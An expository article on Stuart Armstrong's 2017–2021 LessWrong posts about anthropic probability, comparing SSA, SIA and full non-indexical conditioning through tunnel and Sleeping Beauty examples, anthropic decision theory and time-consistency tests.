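# Stuart Armstrong's posts on anthropic probability, 2017 to 2021

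## What anthropic probability is and the three rules Armstrong examined

Anthropic probability is probability that takes into account that the person reasoning exists and could be one of several observers. It matters when theories differ over how many observers there are. For example, humanity might die out within a few centuries or settle the galaxy, and the universe might be full of life or almost empty of it. Philosophers, physicists and statisticians disagree about what, if anything, a person should conclude about such theories from being alive. Between 2017 and 2021, Stuart Armstrong, who had worked on the subject at the University of Oxford, examined three rival rules for anthropic probability in posts on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality.

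In *Anthropics*, Armstrong (2021) adapted older thought experiments into a simple case where the rules give different answers. A powerful being builds a tunnel and flips a fair coin. On heads it creates one person in the tunnel, and on tails it creates 99. You wake up in the tunnel knowing all of this except how the coin landed. What is the probability of heads?

Suppose the being ran the experiment 200 times. It would get about 100 heads and 100 tails, and so create about 100 people in heads worlds and 9,900 in tails worlds. Of the 10,000 people who wake up in a tunnel, 100 are in a heads world, so counting people gives heads a probability of 1/100. This is the answer under the self-indication assumption (SIA). If we count worlds instead, heads keeps its probability of 1/2, because every world has someone who wakes up, and waking up is therefore no evidence about the coin. This is the answer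 under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), provided the people in the tunnel are the only observers considered.

### SSA, SIA and the reference class

Both names come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), by the statistician Radford Neal, rejects SSA but quotes Bostrom's preliminary wording of it, under which one should reason "as if one were a random sample" from all the observers in one's reference class. A reference class is the set of observers among whom you count yourself as a random member, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. The sample includes only observers who actually exist, so having more observers does not make a world more probable to begin with.

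The rule is persuasive when the number of observers is fixed. Bostrom (2002), in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, imagines a world of a hundred prisoners, ninety in cells painted blue on the outside and ten in cells painted red. A prisoner who cannot see the paint should be 90 percent confident of being in a blue cell. If all the prisoners held the same probability and it were any other figure, a bookmaker could offer them bets on which they would be certain to lose money as a group. Bostrom also gives a scientific reason for the rule. In a large enough universe, almost any misleading measurement has been made by someone, so the fact that someone has measured a value is almost no evidence for it. He argues that your own measurement is evidence because most observers' measurements are sound and you may treat yourself as a randomly chosen observer.

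The difficulty is in choosing the class. Suppose that N other people live outside the tunnel and you count them in. A random member of the class is in the tunnel with probability 1/(N + 1) on heads and 99/(N + 99) on tails, so finding yourself there now favours tails. Armstrong works out the resulting probability of heads as

(N + 99) / (100N + 198).

This probability is 1/2 with no outsiders and about 9 percent with ten, and it approaches 1/100 as N grows. The coin and the tunnel are the same in each case, so the probability changes only because of the decision about who counts.

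Under Bostrom's SIA, your own existence is a reason to favour theories with many observers over theories with few, other things being equal. Bostrom adds this principle to SSA rather than replacing SSA with it, so Neal calls the pair "SSA+SIA". Armstrong and LessWrong's reference entry, *Self-Indication Assumption*, use "SIA" for the combination, which means reasoning as if you were drawn at random from all possible observers, weighted by their probability of existing. The tunnel has 100 possible occupants, each with a probability of 1/2 of existing, and only one of them would exist if the coin landed heads.

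In this combined form, the outsiders don't affect the result. Counting them multiplies the weight of the heads world by N + 1 and that of the tails world by N + 99, but the chances of being in the tunnel have those same numbers as denominators, so they cancel and the ratio stays at 1 to 99. Armstrong (2019), in *In SIA, reference classes (almost) don't matter*, wrote out the general proof for finite cases. The only condition, which explains the "almost" in the title, is that the reference class must contain all your exact copies. An exact copy is an observer whose experiences so far are indistinguishable from yours from the inside, even if it is made of different matter or is in a different place.

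SSA and SIA assign different starting probabilities, but later evidence changes the odds by the same factor under both. In Incubator, another of Bostrom's cases, a machine creates one man with a black beard if a coin lands tails, and two men, one with a black beard and one with a white, if it lands heads. While the rooms are dark, SSA gives tails a probability of 1/2 and SIA gives it 1/3. Then the lights go on and you see that your beard is black. This was certain on tails and had a probability of 1/2 on heads, so the odds of tails double under both rules, which raises its probability to 2/3 under SSA and 1/2 under SIA. The SSA result has the same structure as the Doomsday argument, which infers from our early place in human history that humanity will probably end sooner than we thought. Under SIA, the starting bias towards more people exactly offsets the shift.

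Bostrom thinks that offset has unacceptable consequences. *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* alters Incubator so that heads creates a million observers. SIA then makes heads almost certain before anyone has made any observations, even if heads started with a probability of one in a thousand. In the limit, SIA makes an infinite universe certain over a finite one, again without any observations. Bostrom's best-known version of this objection is the presumptuous philosopher, who uses SIA to tell physicists that they need not run their experiment.

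SSA avoids these results but requires a choice of reference class. Bostrom compares this to choosing a prior, the probability one starts from before seeing the evidence, where many people accept some freedom. Neal rejects the comparison because choosing a class, unlike choosing a prior, expresses no beliefs about the world and so should not change what we believe about facts. The choice can also lead people with the same information to disagree. Armstrong (2018), in *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities*, supposes that everyone expects only one sex to exist in the future. A man whose class is men should conclude that future people will be female, since having fewer men in total makes his own position less unusual. By the same reasoning, a woman whose class is women should conclude that they will be male. Armstrong (2019), in *The questions and classes of SSA*, later allowed that two classes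 have some claim to be natural, one containing everything that has ever existed and the other containing only the beings subjectively indistinguishable from oneself. This narrows the choice but does not settle it, because the two classes are very different.

### Full non-indexical conditioning

Neal designed his own rule, full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), to avoid reference classes. Under FNC, you condition on the fact that someone with exactly your memories and experiences exists, but not on any information about which such person you are. That information is called "indexical" because it concerns your place in the world rather than what the world contains. To apply FNC, you only need a way to compute the probability, under each theory, that a person with your memories exists.

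The conditioning must be "full", meaning that it uses everything you know, as an example of Neal's shows. You are one of an unknown number of subjects in an experiment, anywhere from 1 to 20, with each number equally likely beforehand. Alone in a room, you flip a coin three times and get heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on the fact that some subject recorded that sequence, the probability that there are 20 subjects is 6.9 percent and the probability that there is only one is 0.9 percent. Those figures are wrong, because you had to record some sequence, so the particular one should not matter, and the fact that you were recruited should favor each possible number of subjects in proportion to its size. Suppose you also condition on everything else you know, including your age, your school and your taste in music. Any given subject has a minute chance of matching all of it, so the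 chance that somebody matches is very nearly proportional to the number of subjects. The figures become 9.5 percent and 0.5 percent, a ratio of 20 to 1, which is also the result of using the indexical fact that the subject was you.

The tunnel works the same way. Let ε be the tiny probability that any given person has precisely your memories. Someone with your memories exists with probability ε on heads and 1 − (1 − ε)^99, or very nearly 99ε, on tails. The probability of heads is then about 1/100, as under SIA. But if all 99 people wake with identical memories, a person with your memories is certain to exist either way, and the probability of heads stays at 1/2, as under SSA. The FNC answer therefore depends on how much the copies have seen, which is why Armstrong charges that the rule contradicts itself over time. Neal mostly considers universes too small to be likely to contain two people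 with the same memories, where FNC and SIA agree.

### Sleeping Beauty

Most of the argument over these rules has used the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle with one person instead of many. Adam Elga introduced it to the philosophical literature in 2000. According to the mathematician Barlow, Robert Stalnaker named it and Arnold Zuboff had an earlier version.

Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday, wake her on Monday, and later put her back to sleep. If a fair coin lands tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. If it lands heads, she sleeps until Wednesday, when the experiment ends. She knows the plan in advance, but she can't tell the day from anything she sees. What probability should she give to heads when she wakes before Wednesday?

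David Lewis answered 1/2. He argued that Sleeping Beauty rightly gives heads a probability of 1/2 on Sunday and learns nothing new by waking, since she already knew she would wake at least once. SSA gives the same answer when her reference class contains only her own awakenings. Elga answered 1/3 because, over many repetitions, a third of all awakenings follow heads. SIA also gives 1/3, as does FNC when small details differ from one awakening to the next.

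Neal regards the case for a 1/3 probability of heads as conclusive, partly because of a bet. Each time Beauty wakes, she may accept a bet that wins her 2 dollars on tails and loses her 3 dollars on heads. If she always accepts, she makes 4 dollars on tails, because she bets twice, and loses 3 dollars on heads, for an average profit of 50 cents per experiment. Yet if she gives heads a probability of 1/2, she expects to lose 50 cents on each bet. If she gives heads 1/3, she expects to gain about 33 cents on each bet, so she accepts.

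### Anthropic decision theory

The bet can also support a different conclusion, which Armstrong had drawn years before his posts on probability. Anthropic decision theory (ADT) finds the best action for linked copies, agents whose choices go together, without first assigning an anthropic probability. Beauty will decide the same way on Monday and Tuesday, so ADT evaluates the policy of accepting or refusing, with the coin's probability left at 1/2. If she cares about total winnings, accepting is worth 50 cents on average. If she cares about average winnings per awakening, accepting brings 2 dollars on tails against a loss of 3 on heads, so she should refuse. Her choice depends on what she values, and she doesn't need to settle whether heads "really" has probability 1/2 or 1/3. Armstrong made the practical claim that following ADT secures certain gains, not that it is the ideal decision theory.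 Armstrong (2021) collected the original posts from November 2011, and a further one from October 2014, in *Anthropic Decision Theory*.

### The posts, 2017 to 2021

The later posts start from ADT and the doubt about probability that came with it. Most of the dates below come from *Anthropics*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject.

- 31 August to 1 November 2017: *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory*, *Simplified Anthropic Doomsday* and *Anthropic reasoning isn't magic*.
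- 14 to 20 June 2018: *Anthropics made easy?*, *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities* and *Anthropics and Fermi*. The second of these, from 19 June, contains the flat statement that "anthropic probability is not a coherent concept".
- 19 and 21 December 2018: *Anthropic paradoxes transposed into Anthropic Decision Theory* and *Anthropic probabilities and cost functions*.
- 14 January 2019: *Anthropics: Full Non-indexical Conditioning (FNC) is inconsistent* and, a few hours later, *Anthropic probabilities: answering different questions*, where Armstrong gave up the view that only decisions have answers.
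- 17 January 2019: *In SIA, reference classes (almost) don't matter*, *The questions and classes of SSA*, *Solving the Doomsday argument* and *Anthropics is pretty normal*, all within about two hours.
- 2 March 2020: *Anthropics over-simplified: it's about priors, not updates*, a short post for people with no background in the subject.
- May to July 2021: the sequence *Practical Guide to Anthropics*, which recommends SIA as the default. Its new posts begin with *Anthropics: different probabilities, different questions* on 6 May and *SIA is basically just Bayesian updating on existence* on 4 June, followed by *Non-poisonous cake: anthropic updates are normal*. *Practical anthropics summary* and a second post on the Fermi question, why we see no sign of alien life, both appeared on 8 July.

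## Stating the question before calculating the probability

Armstrong's central claim is that SIA, SSA and FNC are correct answers to different questions about proportions. In ordinary cases these questions have the same answer, so people don't notice that there are several, and each one seems to be what "probability" means. The answers can differ when the number of observers is uncertain. You therefore have to say what you are counting before you calculate the probability of heads in the tunnel.

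### The four questions

In May 2021, Armstrong stated the questions for a feature X that you might or might not have, such as being in a world where the coin landed heads:

1. What proportion of possible observers have X?
2. What proportion of possible observers exactly like you have X?
3. What is the average proportion of possible observers with X?
4. What is the average proportion of possible observers exactly like you with X?

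Observers "exactly like you" are your exact copies. To answer questions 1 and 2, you pool the observers from every possible world and take a single proportion, which gives SIA both times. To answer questions 3 and 4, you take proportions inside each world and then average over the worlds. This gives SSA if you average over all observers and FNC if you average over your exact copies.

Armstrong adapts an example of Bostrom's to show how the questions lead to the same answer. You drive into a dark tunnel, which automatically shunts you into the left or the right lane. You can't see any other cars, but the radio reports that there are 99 cars in the right lane and one in the left. Each question gives a 1 percent probability that you are in the left lane, though the reasoning is different for each.

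- Pool all the possible drivers in such tunnels. For every hundred of them, one is in the left lane.
- Pool only the drivers with exactly your experiences. Suppose that one driver in Ω has them. This fraction must be the same in both lanes, since otherwise you could work out your lane from your experiences, so it cancels and leaves 1 in 100.
- Take a world with t such tunnels and N people outside them. Left-lane drivers make up t/(N + 100t) of its population, and all tunnel drivers make up 100t/(N + 100t). The ratio is 1 to 100 in every world, so the averages have the same ratio.
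- Average over worlds again, but count only your exact copies. Each copy in a tunnel is equally likely to be in any of the hundred cars, so the ratio is still 1 to 100.

The routes agree because both lanes are in the same world. Every world with such a tunnel has the same ratio, so it doesn't matter how much weight each world gets. In the coin case, one person wakes in the tunnel on heads and 99 on tails. Everybody in a given world shares the same coin result, so the proportion of them in a heads world is either 1 or 0, and the answer depends entirely on the weights.

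| What you count among people in the tunnel | Rule | Left lane | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of possible observers | SIA | 1% | 1% |
| Proportion of possible exact copies | SIA | 1% | 1% |
| Average proportion of observers | SSA | 1% | 50% with nobody outside the tunnel, less with outsiders |
| Average proportion of exact copies | FNC | 1% | 50% while all 99 have identical experiences, about 1% once they differ |

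SIA weights each possible observer by the probability of their world, which is easy to miss with a fair coin because the two worlds are equally probable. If the coin landed heads nine times in ten, the single heads occupant would have a weight of 0.9, and the 99 tails occupants would have a weight of 0.1 each, or 9.9 combined. The probability of heads under SIA would then be 0.9/10.8, or about 8 percent.

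### Why the reference class cancels under SIA

The outsiders cancel in general, as they did in the tunnel. The proof in *In SIA, reference classes (almost) don't matter* assumes a finite number of possible universes, where universe Uᵢ has prior probability P(Uᵢ). R(Uᵢ) is the number of members of your reference class in that universe, and R₀(Uᵢ) is the number of your exact copies there, all of whom belong to the class.

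Under SIA, you first weight each universe by the size of the class, which gives P(Uᵢ) × R(Uᵢ). Then you take account of your own experiences. A random member of the class has them with probability R₀(Uᵢ)/R(Uᵢ), so you multiply by that fraction:

P(Uᵢ) × R(Uᵢ) × R₀(Uᵢ)/R(Uᵢ) = P(Uᵢ) × R₀(Uᵢ).

The size of the class has cancelled. Dividing by the sum of these weights over all the universes turns them into probabilities.

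When a reader found the result strange, Armstrong explained that a larger class makes a universe more likely but makes you less likely to be one specific member of that class. It also doesn't matter whether you start with all humans and narrow the class to those alive today and then to yourself, or start with yourself.

SIA therefore weights each universe by the number of your exact copies in it. Armstrong pointed out in June 2021 that if no universe contains more than one, this is ordinary Bayesian updating on the fact that you exist.

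### Why it stays under SSA

SSA leaves out the first step and weights each universe by P(Uᵢ) × R₀(Uᵢ)/R(Uᵢ). The size of the reference class, R(Uᵢ), is still in the denominator, so doubling the class in one universe halves that universe's weight relative to the others.

This is why outsiders change the SSA answer in the coin case. The coin is fair, so the probability of heads is the tunnel's share of the reference class on heads, divided by the sum of its shares on heads and on tails.

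| Outsiders in the class | Share in the tunnel on heads | Share in the tunnel on tails | Probability of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 90.8% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 49.7% | 2.0% |
| Very many (N) | about 1/N | about 99/N | about 1% |

SSA's answer approaches SIA's when the tunnel holds a negligible part of the reference class in both worlds, because the tunnel's shares of the class in the two worlds are then in a ratio of about 1 to 99.

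A commenter on the proof thought the contrast was exaggerated, because an advocate of SSA could avoid choosing a class by always using the class of all observers, and SIA also needs some concept of an observer, or at least of an exact copy. Fixing the class this way would make SSA's answers definite, but they would still depend on whether, say, an ape or a computer program counts as an observer. Under SIA, that makes no difference unless the ape or program has exactly your experiences.

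### Sleeping Beauty learns that it is Monday

New information can also change the reference class, which is easy to miss. In January 2019 Armstrong considered a version of Sleeping Beauty in which, at each awakening, the experimenters eventually tell her what day it is. Before they do, SSA gives tails a probability of 1/2, which answers the question "What proportion of universes where versions of me exist are tails universes?"

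Suppose the experimenters now tell Beauty that it is Monday. The obvious new question is what proportion of the universes where versions of her exist on a Monday are tails universes. Beauty wakes on Monday however the coin lands, so the answer is still 1/2. But if they had told her it was Tuesday, she would have become certain of tails, so learning that it is Monday ought to lower the probability of tails. It doesn't, because the reference class has changed from all of Beauty's awakenings to only her Monday awakenings.

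To keep the original class, she has to imagine picking one of her awakenings at random in each universe, then ask what proportion of the universes where she picks a Monday are tails universes. Armstrong gives the answer as 1/4, but that is the probability that the coin landed tails *and* she picks a Monday (1/2 × 1/2). The probability of heads and Monday is 1/2, so the total probability of Monday is 3/4, and the probability of tails given Monday is 1/4 divided by 3/4, or 1/3. Armstrong's point still holds, since 1/3 is also different from 1/2.

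Under SIA, Beauty's probability of tails on Monday is 1/2 whether she starts with all her awakenings or only the Monday ones. If she starts with all of them, tails has a probability of 2/3, which falls to 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday. If she counts only Monday awakenings from the start, there is one on heads and one on tails. Under SSA, she has to specify which awakenings she is counting, called her reference class, and specify it again after each new piece of information. Armstrong concluded that the question defines the reference class.

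### From no answer to several

Armstrong did not always think that such questions had answers. Armstrong (2011), the paper on ADT, argued that a few principles settle the variants of Sleeping Beauty once the decision she faces is fully specified. *Anthropic probabilities and cost functions*, from December 2018, explains why one might go further and deny that heads has any anthropic probability until we know what the person wants.

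*Anthropic probabilities and cost functions* starts from a standard way to measure belief. You name a number p for the probability of some event, and your cost is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. You minimise your expected cost by naming the probability you hold. With copies, several people have costs, and neither the rule nor the facts about the coin determine whether to average those costs or add them. Suppose everyone in the tunnel names the same p for heads. If you average the costs within each world, you minimise (1 − p)² + p², and the best p is 1/2, as under SSA. If you add them, you minimise (1 − p)² + 99p², and the best p is 1/100, as under SIA.

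A month later, in *Anthropic probabilities*, Armstrong kept this reasoning but changed the conclusion. The setting is a long series of experiments, each equally likely to create a small universe with one copy of you or a large one with ω copies. The proportion of your copies in large universes tends to ω/(1 + ω), as *Anthropic probabilities: answering different questions* puts it, and the proportion of universes that are large tends to 1/2. Both figures are exact and correct. Armstrong had previously treated "the anthropic probability" as one question and inferred from its lack of a single answer that only decisions were real. On the new view, decision theory gives a single answer because it picks out the question that matters for the decision. Armstrong also suggested that the debate has lasted so long because none of the questions is simple and stable enough to match people's intuitive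 idea of anthropic probability.

### How aims select a question

Whether Sleeping Beauty should take her bet depended on whether she cared about total or average winnings. The tunnel example shows how each aim matches a rule. Suppose that everyone who wakes in the tunnel can take a bet that wins 1 dollar on tails and loses a fixed sum on heads, and that they all make the same choice.

A total utilitarian, who wants the largest sum of welfare, would accept any loss below 99 dollars on heads, because 99 people win on tails. A person who cared only about their own winnings would do the same if they gave heads a probability of 1/100, the SIA figure. An average utilitarian, who wants the highest welfare per person, would accept only losses below 1 dollar, and a selfish person who gave heads a probability of 1/2 would do the same. In Armstrong's terms, total utilitarians do best by working out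 where most of the copies are, while average utilitarians do best by working out which universe they are in.

An average utilitarian must also decide whose welfare to average, which is again a choice of reference class. If the average includes ten outsiders, the largest acceptable loss rises from 1 dollar to almost 10 dollars, which matches the SSA probability of 9.1 percent.

Some of SSA's paradoxes then look like oddities of average utilitarianism. In a thought experiment called UN++, a world government wants to prevent painful but non-fatal gamma-ray bursts, and resolves to create a huge number of extra people if one occurs. Under SSA, this resolution makes a burst less probable, which seems absurd. Armstrong pointed out that an average utilitarian has a reason to adopt the plan even if it has no effect on the bursts, because the extra people would lower the average amount of pain per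 person.

For decisions, the relevant group to count is everyone whose decision is correlated with yours. Counting only exact copies is often wrong, because people who are not identical to you may still make choices linked to yours, and copies with identical experiences may have opposed interests.

By July 2021 Armstrong had come to prefer SIA as the default for typical situations. He found the SIA questions more natural because they compare totals instead of averaging ratios, and he found total utilitarianism more natural than average utilitarianism. He presented this as a personal judgement, and it does not follow from the four questions. All four extend the ordinary idea of probability equally well in the car tunnel, and whether to maximise total or average welfare is disputed in ethics.

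### Objections

Armstrong also described the choice between SIA and SSA as a choice between wanting most of your copies to be correct and wanting your copies to be correct in most universes. The forum user dadadarren replied with a third goal, which ignores copies: "What if I just want to be correct". Suppose an alien tosses a coin while you sleep and, on tails, splits you in half and completes each half into a whole person. According to dadadarren, you could go through this many times and would experience heads and tails about equally often. On this view, you don't need a reference class, because you know from the inside which experiences are yours.

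Armstrong answered with the original Sleeping Beauty problem. If Beauty always guesses tails, she is right in 50 percent of experiments and in 67 percent of her guesses. Dadadarren then proposed that Beauty start a shorter experiment as soon as she wakes, then a shorter one inside that, and keep her own tally before any memory loss. Armstrong accepted this as one valid way, among others, of keeping score.

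That reply may concede too much. *Sleeping Beauty, Cloning Beauty, and Frequentist Arguments In Anthropic Paradoxes* also claims that the relative frequency approaches 1/2 from Beauty's own perspective, but a commenter objected that most of the Beauties would see one side of the coin twice as often as the other. The arithmetic supports the commenter. Every tails produces two people who both go on to further tosses, so after many rounds a typical Beauty remembers about two tails for each heads. An even tally is typical only if you follow a single line of descent, picking one of the two people at random at each split. Dadadarren holds that "I" already picks out the line, with no random choice, and anyone who rejects this has no reason to expect an even tally.

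Another commenter on the May 2021 post complained that all the questions concern frequencies. People also want to know what their probabilistic model of the world implies for them, which is a question about subjective probability. The weights on possible worlds can be degrees of belief, and the cost rule of 2018 can measure belief without repeating anything. But someone still has to decide whether to add or average the costs, so switching to subjective probability isn't enough to settle the choice between SIA and SSA. A commenter on *Anthropic probabilities* hoped that experience could help settle it. They argued that if copying is physically possible, tiny copying events must be happening to us all the time, and our memories should record which frequencies result. Another user asked which events of this kind could have enough weight to notice, and nobody in the thread answered.

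A deeper disagreement is about whether beliefs should depend on the decisions they lead to. The LessWrong post *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* opposes the view that beliefs are reasonable only if they lead to good decisions. (EDT, or evidential decision theory, rates an action by what one should expect given that one takes it.) In the post's account, a person first uses principles of evidence to work out how confident to be, and then acts. It would be strange if becoming less selfish, or changing one's theory of rational choice, changed how likely it was that a coin had landed heads. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly argues that people can bet as they like without adjusting their credence to match.

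This objection applies most strongly to Armstrong's 2018 view, on which probabilities didn't exist without preferences. From 2019 on, he holds that each question has an answer that doesn't depend on preferences, and that aims only determine which answer is useful. His 2021 preference for SIA is more vulnerable to the objection than this position, because it rests partly on total utilitarianism, a theory of value that provides no evidence about how a coin landed.

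However, treating beliefs as basic does not settle whether to use SIA or SSA. In the post's derivation, the choice depends on how likely you were to exist in a given world. The derivation gives SSA if your existence was guaranteed wherever conditions allowed it, and SIA if your existence was more likely the more observers there were. Armstrong finds both answers defensible and calls this likelihood "strange".

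## Testing whether a rule stays consistent over time

Once you have settled what you are counting, you can test a rule by comparing the probability it gives you now with those it could give you later. Ordinary probability is time-consistent, meaning that today's probability equals the average of the probabilities you might hold later, weighted by how likely you are to hold each. Suppose you give rain tomorrow a probability of 50 percent, and a forecast will move you to either 80 or 20 percent. The two forecasts must then be equally likely. If you were sure the forecast would move you to 80 percent, your probability should already be 80 percent. In January 2019 Armstrong argued that FNC fails this test.

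### Neal's case for using all the evidence

Neal presents FNC as an application of the standard rule of conditioning on all the information you have. When you forecast the weather, you can ignore the name of your kindergarten teacher because it is irrelevant, and including it wouldn't change the result. In anthropic puzzles it is unclear which facts are irrelevant, so Neal conditions on every memory.

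Neal tests the rules with imaginary companions, who have the same information as you and so should reach the same conclusions. In Sleeping Beauty, the companion is a Prince who sleeps in the same room and wakes on both Monday and Tuesday however the coin lands, with his memory of Monday erased. When he wakes and sees that Beauty is awake, he should give heads a probability of 1/3, because she had a 1/2 chance of being awake with him if the coin landed heads and was certain to be awake if it landed tails. If Beauty uses SSA and counts only her own awakenings, she says 1/2, so the two disagree despite having the same information. If both of them count all the awakenings of both people, they agree on 2/5, but that answer depends on the number of companions. If they use FNC, they agree on 1/3.

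Another of Neal's cases involves no memory loss. A sailor tosses a coin to decide whether to have a child with one woman (heads) or with each of two women in different ports (tails). On heads, he chooses the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook he hasn't read. You are his child, and you don't know whether you have a half-sibling. Your mother had a 1/2 chance of having a child with him on heads and was certain to have one on tails, so the probability of heads is 1/3. If you later learn that your city comes first in the guidebook, your birth was certain either way, and the probability of heads returns to 1/2. Neal considers Beauty's situation the same in all important respects.

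The sailor's two children would lead visibly different lives. Armstrong's argument starts from people who do not yet differ at all.

### Armstrong's counterexample

Suppose the universe contains either one copy of you or N copies, with equal probability. The copies begin with identical experiences and never communicate. Each then sees and remembers n independent random bits, such as tosses of a fair coin, and you see a particular sequence s.

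In the small universe, the probability that someone sees s is 2^−n. In the large universe, each copy misses s with probability 1 − 2^−n, so all N miss it with probability (1 − 2^−n)^N, and at least one sees it with probability 1 − (1 − 2^−n)^N. The two universes started out equally likely, so under FNC the probability of the large one is

[1 − (1 − 2^−n)^N] / [1 − (1 − 2^−n)^N + 2^−n].

With no bits, both chances are 1 and the probability is 1/2. When there are far more than N possible sequences, the chance that someone in the large universe sees s is nearly N × 2^−n, so the odds approach N to 1, as under SIA. The table uses N = 100 as an example.

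| Bits remembered | Someone sees s, 1 copy | Someone sees s, 100 copies | Large universe under FNC | Large universe under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 99.0% |
| 1 | 50% | almost 100% | 66.7% | 99.0% |
| 3 | 12.5% | almost 100% | 88.9% | 99.0% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 54.4% | 98.6% | 99.0% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.0095% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The formula depends on the number of bits but not on their values. Before the first toss, you therefore know that after the twentieth you will give the large universe a probability of 99.0 percent, whatever you see. Yet under FNC, your probability should stay at 50 percent for now.

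The random bits only simplify the arithmetic, and ordinary experience has the same effect. In *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities*, from the previous June, a coin toss decides how many copies of you to make, and FNC changes the odds over the following minutes as the copies' experiences diverge. If those experiences are not fully random, the odds still change, but more slowly.

A bookmaker could exploit this by selling you a ticket that pays 100 dollars if the universe is small. At a probability of 50 percent, you would pay 50 dollars for it. Twenty bits later, you would value it at about 99 cents and sell it back for a dollar, so every copy of you in either universe would lose 49 dollars.

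A commenter on the June post suggested a way to avoid this problem by combining FNC with a decision theory in which you choose for all your exact copies at once. If you care about their total winnings, buying the ticket at price x gains 100 − x in the small universe and loses 100x in the large one, because a hundred people buy it. You would then pay only about 99 cents from the start. As the bits arrive, the odds of the large universe rise while the number of people choosing with you falls, and the two effects cancel exactly. This protects your money, but your stated probability still moves predictably from 50 to 99 percent.

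### Why you can predict the change

In the one-bit case, the probability that someone sees a 0 is 1/2 in the small universe and almost 1 in the large one, or about 3/4 overall. The probability that someone sees a 1 is the same. The two overall probabilities add up to more than 1 because both statements are almost certainly true in the large universe. Time consistency holds when exactly one of the possible pieces of evidence turns out to be true, but here both can be.

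An outsider could ask whether anyone saw a 0. If the answer is yes, the outsider should raise the probability of the large universe to 2/3, as FNC says. If the answer is no, the universe is almost certainly small. The probability of a yes is 3/4, and 3/4 × 2/3 is 1/2, so the outsider's expected probability hasn't changed. But you choose which sequence to ask about after you have seen it, so the answer is always yes, and there is no chance of a no to offset the increase.

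A commenter on Armstrong's post made nearly the same diagnosis. If your copies agreed in advance to guess only on seeing a certain sequence, the FNC figures would describe their situation correctly, but FNC uses those figures without any such agreement.

### Forgetting reverses the change

Suppose the copies now start to forget. While you remember all twenty bits, you give the large universe a probability of 99.0 percent. If everyone forgets all but the last bit, someone in the large universe has almost certainly seen the bit you remember, and your probability falls to 66.7 percent. If you forget that bit too, it falls to 50 percent.

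Forgetting can also change an ordinary probability predictably. If you see a coin land heads and then forget it, your probability of heads goes from 1 back to 1/2, which is the average of the probabilities the two results would have given you, 1 and 0. But here every sequence led to 99.0 percent, so you should be able to forget the sequence and keep the conclusion. Under FNC you can't, even if you remember that you once saw twenty bits and know what you concluded from them.

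One reader wondered whether this might be a feature, since it would let people manipulate probabilities by remembering or forgetting things. That is hard to accept if the probability is supposed to be a belief about how many people exist, because watching a coin and then forgetting the results doesn't change that number.

Another reader thought that the example was just Sleeping Beauty again, and that the fault was not specific to FNC. Someone replied that Sleeping Beauty depends on amnesia, and similar puzzles depend on duplication, but neither happens in the main example between the 50 percent and 99 percent probabilities. All the copies exist from the beginning, and they only watch some coins.

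The same reader also suggested that FNC answers slightly different questions before and after the bits. This is close to the view Armstrong published a few hours later, and it is correct but incomplete. Under FNC, the question is always about your exact copies, and the bits change who they are.

### FNC as SSA with a shrinking class

Three days later, Armstrong made the point more precisely, writing that FNC is essentially SSA with your exact copies as the reference class, as far as the probabilities of universes are concerned. Every member of that class has your experiences, so SSA rules out the universes with no copies and weights the rest by their prior probabilities, as FNC does.

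This class shrinks as the copies diverge. In the large universe of the example, it has 100 members before the first bit and about 50 after it. After twenty bits, you are almost certainly its only member. Each time the class shrinks, you are in effect applying SSA again from scratch.

Armstrong restores consistency by fixing the reference class at one moment. The class then consists of everyone who was ever in the state you were in at that moment, however much they have diverged since. If you fix it before the first bit, the large universe has a probability of 50 percent. In both universes, a fraction 2^−n of the class on average goes on to see any given sequence of n bits, so seeing the bits doesn't change that probability. If someone in the class is later duplicated, the two successors must share that person's weight, or the inconsistency returns.

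You still have to choose when to fix the reference class. If you fix it after the twentieth bit instead, you get 99.0 percent and keep that probability from then on. Armstrong advised choosing the latest moment before the first major anthropic decision, since exact copies are the best class for any single decision and a fixed class is only needed to keep several decisions consistent. This is sensible advice about decisions, but it is less satisfying as an account of belief, because it makes the probability that the universe is large depend on when you expect to need that probability.

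### SIA changes when people are copied

SIA passes the test in Armstrong's example, where it gives 99.0 percent throughout, but not when the copying happens later. Suppose there is one of you, and a fair coin will turn you into 100 people if it lands tails. Beforehand, SIA gives tails a probability of 1/2. After the copying, there are 100 people like you on tails and one on heads, so it gives tails 100/101. You can predict this change with certainty, just as you could with FNC.

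FNC eventually gives the same answer here. Immediately after the copying it still gives 1/2, and it moves to 100/101 as the copies diverge. Time consistency therefore gives you a reason to prefer SIA when the copies already exist, but not when someone is about to make them.

*Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities* includes a version in which the change reverses itself. You are duplicated immediately if the coin lands tails, and a minute later if it lands heads. SIA gives tails a probability of 2/3 during that minute and 1/2 afterwards. Changing the reference class doesn't help, because it has no effect under SIA. Armstrong thought that probability could not be a coherent account of belief if you could believe odds of 2:1 while knowing you would soon believe 1:1.

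Several commenters defended SIA. One argued that you lose information when you are copied, because you no longer know that you are not a duplicate. Armstrong replied that the coin has already landed and that the copies remember everything the original knew, so they could reason from the original's point of view. The commenter answered that a copy isn't sure it was ever the original. Another commenter denied that a predictable change of belief is incoherent, since you might know that someone is going to brainwash you. This example shows that such changes can be predicted, but a belief changed by brainwashing isn't the result of good reasoning.

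A better defence is that every alternative has a similar drawback, as Neal's discussion of Sleeping Beauty shows. On Sunday, Beauty gives tails a probability of 1/2. If she later learns that it is Monday, Neal thinks she should still give tails 1/2, because she is like anyone else predicting a fair coin after a good night's sleep. If she learns that it is Tuesday, tails is certain. Her probability on waking should be an average of 1/2 and 1, so it must be more than 1/2, even though she knew on Sunday that she would wake.

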